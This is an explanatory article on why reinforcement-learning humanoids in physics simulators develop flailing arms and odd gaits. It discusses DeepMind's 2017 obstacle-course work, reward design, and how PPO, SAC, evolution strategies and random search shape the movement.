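# Flailing arms and odd postures in humanoids trained by reinforcement learning

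## Simulated humanoids, rewards and what makes a gait odd

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Researchers have used it to make human-shaped bodies walk and run in physics simulators, and the resulting movement often looks strange. The best-known case dates from July 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published videos of an orange figure crossing obstacle courses. The laboratory's announcement, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments* (Heess, Merel and Wang, 2017), shows the figure leaping high over a wide gap. *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* (Science Space & Robots, 2017), published that week, describes its legs as moving in a familiar way while its arms flail or stay above its head. One viewer in the MetaFilter thread *Maybe Don't Force Your Rapidly Developing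 AI to Play QWOP?* (2017) picked out a stretch where the figure runs while "rhythmically pumping one arm in the air".

DeepMind's researchers did not program the pumping arm. They wrote a scoring formula, mostly about forward speed, and training produced the rest.

### The body and its controls

The orange figure is a humanoid, meaning a jointed human-shaped body in a physics simulator. It moves when simulated motors apply torques (turning forces) at its joints. Many experiments use a simpler standard version, the Humanoid benchmark, distributed by the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement-learning software. The foundation's documentation, *Humanoid*, lists a torso, two legs with a thigh, shin and foot each, and two arms with an upper arm and forearm each. Of the 17 motors, three bend and twist the waist, four drive each leg (three at the hip, one at the knee), and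 three drive each arm (two at the shoulder, one at the elbow). The arms therefore have six of the 17 motors, about 35%. The ankles have none, so the body cannot steady itself by pressing down with its toes as a standing person does.

DeepMind's humanoid was somewhat more complicated, with 28 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and 21 joints with motors, according to *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the videos.

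A policy is the learned function, in practice a neural network, that turns what the body senses into joint torques at each time step. Every 0.015 seconds of simulated time on the Humanoid benchmark, the network receives 348 numbers, including joint angles, velocities and the forces on each body part, and outputs 17 torque commands. DeepMind's policy also received a map of ground heights reaching 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to either side, because it had to handle gaps and hurdles.

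### From twitching to running

Training starts from a network with random weights, so the first torques are meaningless. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, looking back after five years, describes this stage as random twitching followed by a quick fall. The benchmark starts the body upright and facing down the track, with a slight random disturbance, so a humanoid that later runs with its body turned sideways learned to do so during training.

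A fall ends the attempt, or episode, under a rule called early termination. On the benchmark, this rule depends only on the height of the torso, and the episode stops if that height leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds. Heess and colleagues tried two rules for their humanoid. One stopped the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Under any of these rules, a humanoid can twist its trunk or flail its arms throughout the episode, provided it stays up.

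At each step the simulator also computes a reward. The reward function is the formula behind that score, and on the benchmark it has four parts:

reward = survival bonus + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

The survival bonus is a fixed amount for every time step before the episode ends. The forward reward is proportional to the speed of the body's centre of mass along the track, whichever way the chest points. The control cost penalises the sum of the squared control signals proportionally, and the contact cost penalises violent collisions. DeepMind's formula has the same core, but it also caps the speed that earns reward and penalises drifting away from the middle of the track.

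The control cost depends only on the commands sent to the motors, so the common description of it as an energy cost is loose. The mechanical work a motor does also depends on how far the joint turns under the torque. An arm that swings limply from the shoulder adds nothing to the control cost, however wildly it moves, while an arm that the motors hold out stiffly adds to it at every step.

The goal of training is to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over one episode. (Many methods discount the return, so that rewards far in the future count for a little less.) Suppose a random push at the hip delays the fall by ten steps in one early attempt. That attempt collects ten more survival bonuses, and training makes the push more likely. Falling at step 200 of 1,000 loses all the rewards from the other 800 steps, so staying up matters a lot from the beginning. Once the body can stay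 up for a while, leaning and stepping forward also earn rewards for speed, and training makes those movements more likely too. It can also reinforce an arm movement that helped the balance a little or merely accompanied the lucky steps.

### Three ways of training a policy

Trial and error requires variation, so training adds random changes, called exploration noise, to the actions or to the network's weights. The three methods behind most of the famous gaits, proximal policy optimization (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) and evolution strategies (ES), differ in where they add the noise and how they use the results.

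PPO puts it in the actions. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set it up, the network outputs an average torque for each joint and the program draws the actual torque from a bell curve around that average. After a batch of steps PPO estimates an advantage $A$ for each action: how much better things went afterwards than they usually go from that position. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within a limit. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

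$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. The "clip" holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so a lucky action gains nothing more in that round once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simpler simulated tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, in part because one task went disastrously. PPO then discards the batch and collects another. DeepMind's 2017 humanoids learned with a variant that penalises large changes to the policy instead of clipping them.

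SAC also varies the actions, but it stores its old experience and keeps learning from it. A second network, the Q-function, uses this experience to learn to predict how much reward will follow if the body takes a given action in a given position, and the policy shifts towards the actions with high predictions. (SAC trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, because a single one tends to overestimate the reward.) In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) also change the objective from the expected sum of rewards $r$ to the expected sum of $r + \alpha H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. When several actions have about the same predicted reward, the policy spreads its probability among them. Arm torques that barely affect the return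 should therefore stay random for longer than leg torques. This randomness cannot fully explain a flailing arm, though, because Haarnoja and colleagues switch the noise off and use the average action when they score a SAC policy.

ES leaves the actions alone and varies the weights. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, make many slightly altered copies of the network, run each copy for a whole episode, and record its return. They then move the weights $\theta$ towards the alterations that did well:

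$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the random alteration in copy $i$, $F_i$ is that copy's return, $n$ is the number of copies, $\sigma$ is the size of the alterations and $\eta$ is the step size. Each copy keeps its alteration for the whole episode, so it tries one consistent way of moving, whereas PPO tries small jitters around its current way of moving. The computers need to exchange only one number per episode. Salimans and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk in ten minutes with 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

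Training involves a lot of chance. Two runs with the same settings can produce different gaits if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Careful researchers therefore repeat their runs. Haarnoja and colleagues, for example, trained five instances of each algorithm with different seeds and plotted the mean, lowest and highest return. Such a plot is good evidence about scores but provides almost no evidence about gaits, because two humanoids can earn the same return with their arms in quite different positions.

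That variety can arise in two ways. An odd gait may be a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it although a very different gait would score higher. Some other run with the same reward should then beat it. Alternatively, the reward may be underspecified, so that many visibly different behaviours score about the same, and an odd gait should roughly tie with an ordinary one. Heess and colleagues reported signs of both across training runs of their humanoid with different random seeds.

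### Two senses of "sparse"

The word "sparse" can cause confusion in discussions of these rewards. Strictly, a sparse reward is one that arrives only rarely. DeepMind uses the word this way for a later task in which a humanoid carries a box. A sparse reward for running would be a single point for reaching the end of the course, which a humanoid that has just started training and only twitches would almost never earn. Salimans and colleagues point out that ES can cope with sparse rewards in one respect, because it uses only the total reward for the episode.

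The running humanoids receive a reward at every time step, so their rewards are dense in time and not sparse in the strict sense.

These rewards are sparse only in the loose sense that they have few terms. The benchmark formula has four and DeepMind's humanoid formula has five, and none of them concerns style, such as where the hands go, how far the trunk twists or whether the left arm mirrors the right. The control cost does apply to the arms, but it penalizes torque, so it would be the same for an elegant movement and a ridiculous one that needed equally large commands. In the 2017 work, however, Heess and colleagues did reward their planar walker, a two-legged body that moves only in a vertical plane, for keeping its torso upright and near a set height. They say the rewards differ between bodies because they adapted formulas from earlier research and did not tune them carefully.

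The usual remedy for a reward that is sparse in time is more frequent feedback. These humanoids already get feedback on their speed at every step, and more of it would not specifically improve how they move their arms.

### What "odd" means, and what it does not

A gait is odd here when it looks unlike human movement. A human observer makes that judgement, and it is not part of the return. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture* (2017), which DeepMind researchers released alongside the obstacle-course work, says that reinforcement learning with simple rewards tends to produce "non-humanlike and overly stereotyped" movement, so it turns to motion capture, recorded human movement that a policy can imitate. An odd gait can still be fast and stable. In their announcement, Heess and colleagues call the behaviour potentially "very robust" but concede that it often does not look human. DeepMind's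 later retrospective is harsher and calls the movements impractical for uses such as robotics, which is a separate complaint from looking strange.

A humanoid can learn an odd gait even in a simulator that gets every force right, because the reward may not penalize movements that would hurt a person. A MetaFilter commenter treated this as a physics error in July 2017, noting that training algorithms are very good at exploiting errors in simulated physics and suggesting that the knees bent strangely because DeepMind had not coded in knee pain. The commenter was right that algorithms exploit such errors, but a policy does this only when it gains reward from motion that correct mechanics would not allow, for instance if a foot sank into the floor and the software flung the whole body forward. Leaving out knee pain is a gap in the reward, since pain is not part of mechanics.

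A more useful test is whether a real body with the same limbs and motors could make the same movement. A person can run with one arm pumping in the air, which is tiring but physically possible, so an odd gait need not involve a simulator error. Heess and colleagues attributed the humanoid's "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits" to redundancies in the task specification and to local optima, without mentioning faulty physics. They also put see-saws on the course and pushed the torso with random forces, and the humanoid coped moderately well. A gait that depended on a delicate numerical error would probably have done worse, though the test was designed to measure robustness rather than to catch exploits.

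The reward code can also contain errors. The Farama Foundation reports that a bug in version 4 of the benchmark kept the contact cost at zero, so policies received no penalty for hard landings. The bug did not affect the simulated mechanics.

Specification gaming is the broader term for satisfying the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. Whether the pumping arm is an example depends on what DeepMind intended, and its announcement supports two readings. DeepMind gives "moving forward without falling" as an example of the simple objectives in the obstacle-course work, and the orange figure did that. But DeepMind also describes the obstacle-course paper and two companion papers as a search for "flexible and natural behaviours", and the pumping arm fails by that standard.

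## DeepMind's 2017 obstacle-course humanoids

Researchers usually got a simulated body to walk well by tuning its reward. Heess and colleagues objected that such rewards are brittle, because a slight change can produce unexpected behaviour, and that it is often unclear what the reward should be for more advanced movements. They chose instead to train the bodies on complicated obstacle courses with a simple reward.

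DeepMind's researchers had two reasons for thinking that training on varied terrain might work. On a course with both easy and hard obstacles, a humanoid can learn on the easy ones and apply the skill to the hard ones, without anyone having to plan the order of training. The second reason bears more directly on odd behaviour. The researchers suspected that policies trained in a narrow setting overfit to it, finding "idiosyncratic solutions" that fail elsewhere. Varied terrain should widen the difference in score between sturdy and fragile ways of moving, so that training favours the sturdy ones.

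If a flailing arm is one of those idiosyncratic solutions, training with hurdles and gaps should get rid of it. Heess and colleagues were mainly interested in skills and robustness and did not design the humanoid runs to test this, but the results mostly suggest that the obstacles do not remove the flailing.

### Bodies and courses

Heess and colleagues trained a planar walker, an ant-like quadruped with four short legs, and the orange humanoid. The planar walker moves only in a vertical plane, so it cannot topple sideways.

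Heess and colleagues' software generated a new course for every episode, which kept a policy from memorising any one of them. Some courses had hurdles to jump or climb, and others had gaps in the ground, walls to weave around (the "slalom"), or platforms above the track that a body had to jump onto or crouch under. A "variable terrain" combined ramps, gaps and hills. For the humanoid, they list gaps, hurdles, variable terrain, slalom walls and mixtures of these, but not platforms. That could matter for the arms, since a low platform is the only one of these obstacles that would regularly hit a hand held overhead.

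The humanoid's sensors also provide more information about the legs than the arms. The policy receives joint angles and velocities, as well as the torso's movement and rotation, but the contact sensors are on the feet and legs, and the joint-torque sensors are in the lower limbs. When a hand strikes a wall, the policy can detect the collision only from how the arm or torso moves afterwards.

### How the training worked

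Learning to cross complicated terrain takes a lot of practice, so Heess and colleagues ran PPO across many parallel processes, called workers, and named the method distributed PPO. Each worker runs the current policy in its own copy of the simulator, collects a stretch of experience, and calculates which change to the network's weights would have raised the score on that stretch. The system averages these changes to update the shared policy, which the workers then use to collect more experience. Heess and colleagues also tried letting workers update the policy without waiting for one another, but this worked less well. When they tested the method on flat ground, one round of training for the humanoid used 128,000 time steps.

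Each worker tries to increase

$$\sum_t \rho_t A_t \;-\; \lambda D \;-\; \xi\,\max(0,\ D-2D_{\text{target}})^2$$

Here $\rho_t$ and $A_t$ are the probability ratio and the advantage from ordinary PPO. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight $\lambda$ goes up after an update that moved the policy too far and down after one that moved it too little. The last term, with weight $\xi$, adds a steeper penalty once $D$ exceeds twice its target.

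Each update therefore stays close to the previous policy, which keeps training stable but also makes odd postures hard to unlearn. A humanoid that runs well with one arm overhead cannot switch to an ordinary arm swing in a single update. It has to pass through intermediate gaits, and if those make it stumble more often, training pushes the arm back up. All the workers share one policy, so a run ends with a single policy regardless of the number of workers, and different gaits appear only when researchers repeat the run with another seed.

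The choice between the two rules for ending an episode after a fall could plausibly change how the humanoid's legs and trunk move. If the rule uses the distance from head to feet, a humanoid that tucks its legs tightly during a jump risks ending the episode in mid-air. A rule based on the head's height above the ground lets it tuck its legs freely but leaves it less room to crouch while standing. Heess and colleagues say that humanoid results are sensitive to the termination condition, among other things, but they do not report which gaits came from which rule.

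### The gaits in the video

Viewers mostly noticed the arms, including the flailing, the overhead positions and the one-armed pumping. A MetaFilter commenter said the arms seemed to help with balance, "almost like a kid running around in airplane mode". The anonymous writer at Science Space & Robots noticed that the humanoid never uses its arms to pull itself over a barrier, and wondered whether it ever needed to.

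Accounts of the leg movement differ. Science Space & Robots found it familiar, whereas the MetaFilter commenter who complained about the knees saw "unrealistic walking patterns" towards the end of the video. Both could be right, because the video compiles clips of different policies. Scroll.in's *Google’s Artificial Intelligent ‘DeepMind’ can now walk* likened the humanoid to a drunk man struggling to get home.

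There is less evidence about the trunk. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) cite the DeepMind paper as an example of "extraneous upper body motion, peculiar gaits, and unrealistic posture". They specialise in animating simulated characters, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they were also presenting a method meant to fix these faults.

Some of the humanoids looked fairly normal. Heess and colleagues report that, for every terrain, several policies performed well and had "visually pleasing gaits", and their paper includes time-lapse sequences of humanoids on gaps, hurdles, slalom walls and variable terrain. They say they deliberately showed several solutions for each terrain in the video, including less attractive ones. The reward had no term for style, but it sometimes produced acceptable-looking movement on the same kinds of course where other runs produced flailing.

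Heess and colleagues do not say whether the video shows the policy's average motor commands or random draws around them. If it shows random draws, some of the jitter is exploration noise left over from training. But noise that changes at every time step largely cancels out over a stride, so it would be a poor explanation for an arm that pumps rhythmically or stays above the head. The policy appears to have learned both.

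### DeepMind's explanation, and why the seeds matter

Heess and colleagues discuss the cause only briefly. They attribute the redundancies and local optima to the humanoid's many degrees of freedom, which make it harder to train than the other bodies.

A redundancy here is a choice that the task leaves open. For example, *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) describes a later set of benchmark tasks that includes a 21-joint humanoid, adapted from a 2012 model that Heess and colleagues also cite for theirs. The humanoid has separate tasks for standing, walking and running. Running backwards or sideways is an acceptable solution, so it is not surprising that the position of a hand is left open too.

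The evidence for the two explanations comes from repeated runs. Humanoids trained with identical settings but different random seeds ended up behaving quite differently. Some of these differences coincided with differences in learning speed or final score, which Heess and colleagues took as a sign of local optima. Others coincided with neither, and the researchers interpreted those as alternative solutions.

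Suppose, using invented numbers, that one humanoid runs with its arms low and levels off at a return of 3,000, while another flails and levels off at 2,200. The flailing run is stuck, but the better gait already earns more reward, so a researcher can fix the problem by searching harder, for instance with more exploration or more seeds, and keeping the best result. If the flailing humanoid also reaches 3,000, searching harder won't help, because both gaits earn the same reward and there is no higher return to find. Picking the highest score will then select a flailing humanoid about as often as any other. The researcher has to change something else, such as the reward, the body or the examples the policy learns from.

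Heess and colleagues found both patterns, so neither explanation covers all the runs, but they do not report which pattern the arms fit. The runs that tied may have differed in stride or in how they approached a hurdle, and the runs that fell behind may have had bad footwork as well as bad arms. One humanoid can easily have both problems, with legs stuck in a mediocre stride and arms that hardly affect the score. They also do not report how many seeds they compared or how close two scores had to be to count as a tie.

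In DeepMind's announcement, Heess and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the movements often do not look human because they "must emerge from scratch". This explains why training does not favour human movement at the beginning, but not why the policy stays odd after long training. Explaining that still requires either a local optimum or a reward that the oddity does not affect. The starting point does seem to matter. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) found that a different humanoid, with 56 motorised joints, learned a visibly more natural run when its episodes began in recorded human poses, even though the objective was still just to run forward.

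### The walker and the quadruped

The other two bodies caused far fewer problems. Across seeds, the planar walker reliably learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to tell obstacles it could climb from those it had to walk around, also with only small differences between seeds. Judging from the video, the Scroll.in writer thought the quadruped "walks like a pro".

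The humanoid is the only one of the three bodies with arms, but they may not explain its odd movements because the bodies differ in several other ways. The stick-figure walker, for example, also has no head, as a writer at MobileSyrup noted.

| Body | Degrees of freedom | Motorised joints | Arms | Posture term in the reward | Differences between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar walker | 9 | 6 | None | Upright torso, torso height | Skills appeared reliably |
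| Quadruped | 12 | 8 | None | Upright torso | Small |
| Humanoid | 28 | 21 | Two | None | Large |

Of these differences, the posture terms make the bodies hardest to compare. The walker and the quadruped earned a small extra reward for staying upright, but the humanoid, which had the strangest posture, had no posture term in its reward. Heess and colleagues did not intend this difference as an experiment. The walker also moves in only two dimensions, so it cannot run sideways or twist its trunk, which rules out a whole class of odd gaits whatever the reward.

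Heess and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the arms by removing them from the humanoid and changing nothing else, or the effect of the posture terms by adding them while keeping the arms. Their comparison fits a simpler explanation, that a body with more motors can move oddly in more ways, whether the extra motors are in the arms, the waist or the hips.

The humanoid's reputation for odd movement also depends partly on its viewers. People know how a person runs, so they notice a raised arm immediately. They have no such expectations about the quadruped, an orange ant with four short legs, and few viewers would object even if it moved very strangely for an animal of its build. This does not explain why the differences between the quadruped's seeds were small, since viewers can compare two runs of the same body without knowing what normal movement looks like.

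### What the clips leave out

Heess and colleagues published learning curves and scores, but no measurement of arm movement and no count of odd runs. They report "several" good-looking policies for each terrain, which could mean several out of five or several out of fifty. They could have produced the same video whether two in ten humanoids flailed or eight in ten.

The selection of clips could have made the humanoids look either more or less natural than they usually were. Researchers generally like to show their best results, which would make the movement look more natural. People also share and remember funny clips more than dull ones, which would make the flailing seem more common than it was. The clips were also meant to show several strategies for each terrain, and a sample chosen for variety will contain more unusual gaits than a random one.

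The video shows that Distributed PPO, with a reward mostly for forward speed, can produce a humanoid that gets over obstacles with its arms in the air. One clip is not enough to show that this outcome is typical. Whether the arm movement helps or hurts is also unknown, because nobody held the arms still and measured the score again.

Better data would have been easy to collect. The simulator calculates the position of every body part at every time step, so a few lines of code could have logged the height of the hands relative to the shoulders and the angle between the chest and the direction of travel. Anyone with those two measurements and the final return for every seed could have checked whether the flailing runs scored worse.

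### Did varied terrain remove the odd gaits?

The 2017 results support the premise well as far as skills are concerned. The reward had no term for jumping or turning, but all three bodies learned to get past obstacles that require them. Heess and colleagues also tested a built-in curriculum. They trained one planar walker on a random mixture of low and high hurdles and another on courses where the hurdles gradually got taller. The second walker improved faster on both easy and hard test courses.

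The claim about idiosyncratic solutions has less support, and the best evidence for it comes from the walkers and quadrupeds. Heess and colleagues trained these bodies either on flat ground or on hurdles, then tested them with altered friction, rubble, slopes and changed motor strength. Those trained on hurdles tended to be more robust, with a notable advantage in some tests. The humanoid coped moderately well with see-saws and shoves, but Heess and colleagues did not report testing a flat-trained humanoid on the same courses, so it is unclear how much the training terrain helped. It is also unclear whether flat-trained humanoids flailed more. Heess and colleagues trained some to compare distributed PPO with other algorithms, but the paper shows only their scores.

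The available humanoid evidence points against the expected benefits of varied terrain. Some visibly different humanoids still learned equally fast and scored equally well, although the terrain was supposed to separate good solutions from bad ones more sharply. Heess and colleagues also report that humanoid results remain sensitive to the algorithm, the exploration strategy, the reward function, the termination rule and the initial weights, although varied terrain was supposed to reduce sensitivity to rewards and other experimental details. (They phrase this as a general remark, so it may partly reflect their experience on flat ground.) When DeepMind looked back at the project in 2022, it wrote in the humanoid's caption that trial and error "can lead to idiosyncratic solutions", which the courses were meant to discourage.

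One likely reason for the odd arm movements is that the courses demanded much more of the legs than of the arms. A hurdle penalizes lifting the feet badly, but it doesn't penalize holding a hand in the air unless the hand upsets the balance enough to cause a fall. The humanoid apparently never needed to grab, push or carry anything. Slalom walls are a possible exception, because an outstretched arm can hit them. If obstacles shape arm movements as well as leg movements, humanoids trained on the slalom should keep their arms closer to the body than humanoids trained on gaps. Heess and colleagues do not make this comparison.

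"Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments" claims less than its premise might suggest. Its discussion says that richer training is likely to improve the quality and robustness of movement, with the explicit caveat that environmental variation may not be sufficient. For the humanoid, the claim about robustness has at least some qualitative support.

Later work on real robots has kept the varied terrain but brought back some control over style. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) train humanoid robots in simulation on flat and rough ground, with altered friction and body mass and with regular shoves, every one to three seconds in the hardest setting. They deliberately keep the reward to fewer than ten terms and say they do not want to enforce a particular style. Even so, the reward penalises extreme joint positions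 and a tilted torso, and they use a training technique that encourages left-right symmetry. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, go further and reward coordinated swinging of the arms and legs. Robot builders have reasons for such terms that did not apply to DeepMind's simulated runner, including hardware that can break. Seo and colleagues also do not report training on rough ground without the posture penalties, so their results do not show how much the terrain alone affects the way the robots move.

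## Gaits on the Humanoid benchmark under PPO, SAC and evolution strategies

DeepMind trained its obstacle-course humanoids with a single algorithm, so its videos cannot show whether the algorithm contributed to the flailing arms. Other researchers trained similar bodies on flat ground with quite different algorithms. If odd gaits arise simply because the reward leaves much of the movement unspecified, every algorithm should produce some. Some algorithms should produce many more than others if the gaits depend on how an algorithm searches.

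The papers that introduced these algorithms, between 2015 and 2018, contain a little evidence about the humanoid's gaits. They were written mostly to show fast learning and high scores. Where they describe the humanoid's movement at all, they mention its legs or its direction of travel but never its arms, so their evidence is more about hopping and walking backwards than flailing.

### The policy-gradient papers

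PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it uses sampled actions to estimate which change in the network's weights would raise the return. An early humanoid result of this kind came from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They trained a two-legged body with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that puts a hard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Their formula, rewritten here as a reward, was

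$$r = v + 0.2 - 10^{-5}\lVert u\rVert^2 - 10^{-5}\lVert f\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $u$ the joint torques and $f$ the impact forces. The 0.2 is a small survival bonus. Without it, the penalties might have taught the policy to end the episode as quickly as possible. No term concerns posture.

Their main contribution was a better estimate of the advantage, which PPO later adopted:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

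$V$ is a learned prediction of future reward, so $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse one step turned out than predicted. The sum credits an action with the differences that follow it, giving less weight to later ones. With $\lambda=0$ only the first difference counts, which is misleading if the predictions are poor. Setting $\lambda=1$ removes the dependence on good predictions but makes the estimate very noisy. The biped learned best with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, so the weights fade over roughly 20 to 70 steps.

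This estimate gives one number for the whole action, and that could matter for the arms. If each motor draws its torque $a_j$ from its own bell curve with mean $\mu_j$, a policy-gradient update pushes each mean in the direction

$$\Delta\mu_j \propto A\,(a_j-\mu_j)$$

with the same $A$ for every motor. Suppose a push at the left hip saves the body from falling while the right shoulder happens to jerk upwards. Training reinforces both. Over many samples the shoulder jerks downwards about as often, so most of the accidental credit cancels, but some always remains. If the shoulder hardly affects the return, only the control cost pulls it back. The arms could then drift into habits that differ from seed to seed. This follows from the formula, but none of these papers tracked the arms to see whether it happens.

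Schulman and colleagues call the results "complex gaits" and provide a strip of frames and a video. Their learning curves average nine runs, which hides any differences in style. They emphasise that a general-purpose network learned to walk without any built-in notion of balance or stepping, which was impressive in 2015 but does not describe how it walked.

In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared algorithms on seven tasks that did not include Humanoid. They then demonstrated PPO on a different humanoid, from a set of simulated tasks called Roboschool. It ran forwards in one task and in another chased a target that moved every 200 timesteps or whenever the humanoid reached it. In the hardest task, cubes pelted the humanoid and it had to get up after falling. The published frames show it running to a target, turning, and running to the next one.

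Frames like these prove that a policy could run and turn, but the researchers chose them, so they don't show how often it did so gracefully. DeepMind's obstacle-course paper is a much better source on PPO's humanoid gaits in 2017.

### Sideways and backward walking

Salimans and colleagues found that a humanoid trained on the benchmark with evolution strategies (ES) learned a very wide variety of gaits, including odd ones such as walking sideways and backwards. They say they never observed such gaits with TRPO, and they interpret this as a sign that ES explores differently and better.

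The sideways and backward gaits are easy to believe, because the forward reward ignores which way the chest points. The contrast with TRPO is less well supported. The paper doesn't report how many of the ES humanoids walked backwards, or how many TRPO humanoids the researchers watched. "Never observed" would be much stronger evidence after 200 TRPO runs than after three. The paper's detailed comparison of the two algorithms covers six simpler tasks, such as hopping and swimming, but not the humanoid.

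DeepMind's results show that an algorithm can produce varied gaits without adding noise to the weights. Heess and colleagues used PPO, which adds noise to actions just as TRPO does, and their humanoids still behaved quite differently from seed to seed. The body and terrain were different, so this doesn't refute the observation about TRPO.

### Noise in actions and noise in weights

Salimans and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient method estimates how to change the weights $\theta$ by

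$$g_{\text{actions}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken at step $t$. ES uses

$$g_{\text{weights}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

where $F$ is the return of a policy with altered weights. The first estimate contains a fresh random choice for each of the $T$ steps, and the second contains a single random alteration $\epsilon$ for the whole episode.

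Salimans and colleagues show that this affects how noisy the estimates are. If individual actions have little correlation with the return, and both methods explore about equally, the variance of the first estimate grows nearly in proportion to $T$, while that of the second does not depend on $T$. An episode on the Humanoid benchmark can last 1,000 steps, so the difference could be large. In practice, policy-gradient methods reduce the variance by discounting later rewards and using predictions such as $V$, which can bias the estimate. One weakness of ES is that it resembles testing random directions in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the task matters more than the number of weights, and they got slightly better results with larger networks.

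Changing a policy's weights, as ES does, can produce gaits that independent action noise almost never would. Suppose a sideways walk requires the waist motor to push slightly to the left for most of the episode. If the action noise has standard deviation $s$ and is independent at every step, its average over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of only about $s/32$. An average push of even $s/3$ would therefore be about ten standard deviations from zero. Changing a few weights can easily produce such a push, because the altered network responds in the same way every time the body is in the same position. ES can therefore try a leaning or turning style for a whole episode and measure its total reward.

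A policy that explores through action noise could still learn to walk sideways. The calculation only shows that a single episode is unlikely to test a new gait from beginning to end. A two-legged body is unstable, so one badly timed jitter can turn it, and the policy then has to learn what to do from there. Many small updates can also add up to a large change.

In ES, chance can also decide between equally good gaits. To reduce noise, Salimans and colleagues test parameter changes in mirrored pairs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, so each pair affects the update through the difference between its two returns. If turning left and turning right are equally good, the pair barely moves the policy in either direction. Small random differences then decide the direction, and later updates build on it. This would lead different seeds to different gaits, even though each run still ends with one policy.

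Other details of the method could also contribute. Salimans and colleagues replace the returns with their ranks so that one outlier episode cannot dominate an update. They report that this makes ES less likely to get stuck in a local optimum early in training. Isolating the effect of the noise would require training the same network on the same reward with each kind of noise, over many seeds, and counting the gaits.

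### A hundred seeds of random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, ran only one type of algorithm, but with 100 random seeds.

Their method, augmented random search (ARS), is a stripped-down relative of ES. It replaces the neural network with a linear policy, in which each motor command is just a weighted sum of the sensor readings. On the current benchmark, with 348 readings and 17 motors, that would be a table of 5,916 weights. ARS tries random changes to this table in both directions and updates the table $M$ by

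$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\big)\,\delta_k$$

Here $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the returns after adding and subtracting the random change $\delta_k$, $b$ is the number of changes used, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the returns. A small change to a fast humanoid's policy can make it fall early, which produces huge differences in return. Without dividing by $\sigma_R$, the steps at iteration 300 would have been about a thousand times larger than at the start. ARS also rescales each sensor reading using its running mean and spread, and Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the humanoid without this rescaling.

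Mania and colleagues' best humanoid policy achieved an average return of 11,600, which they believed was the highest in the literature at the time. The survival bonus in Humanoid-v1, the version they used, was 5 per step, so a humanoid that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn 5,000 minus a small control cost. If it toppled forwards at the end, it could earn slightly more than 5,000. They therefore rejected the thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 that earlier researchers had used as signs of successful locomotion, and used 6,000, as Salimans and colleagues had. The best policy earned about 6,600 more than a motionless one, mostly for forward speed, but Mania and colleagues do not describe how it moved.

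The bonus also affected what ARS learned. With the standard reward, it found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps. The researchers considered these likely local optima, since learning to walk means risking an early fall, so they removed the bonus during training and restored it to measure the final scores. They suspect that the benchmark's designers included the bonus to help policies with random actions, which move constantly anyway. If so, the type of noise affects which strange behaviours are easy to reach, because a policy can stand perfectly still with altered weights but not with noisy motor commands.

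The odd gaits appeared when Mania and colleagues increased the number of random seeds from three to 100. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards, and some moved with a swirling motion. About 70% of the seeds trained successfully. On a machine with 48 processors, a quarter of the runs reached a return of 6,000 within 13 minutes, half within 21 minutes, and three quarters within 45 minutes.

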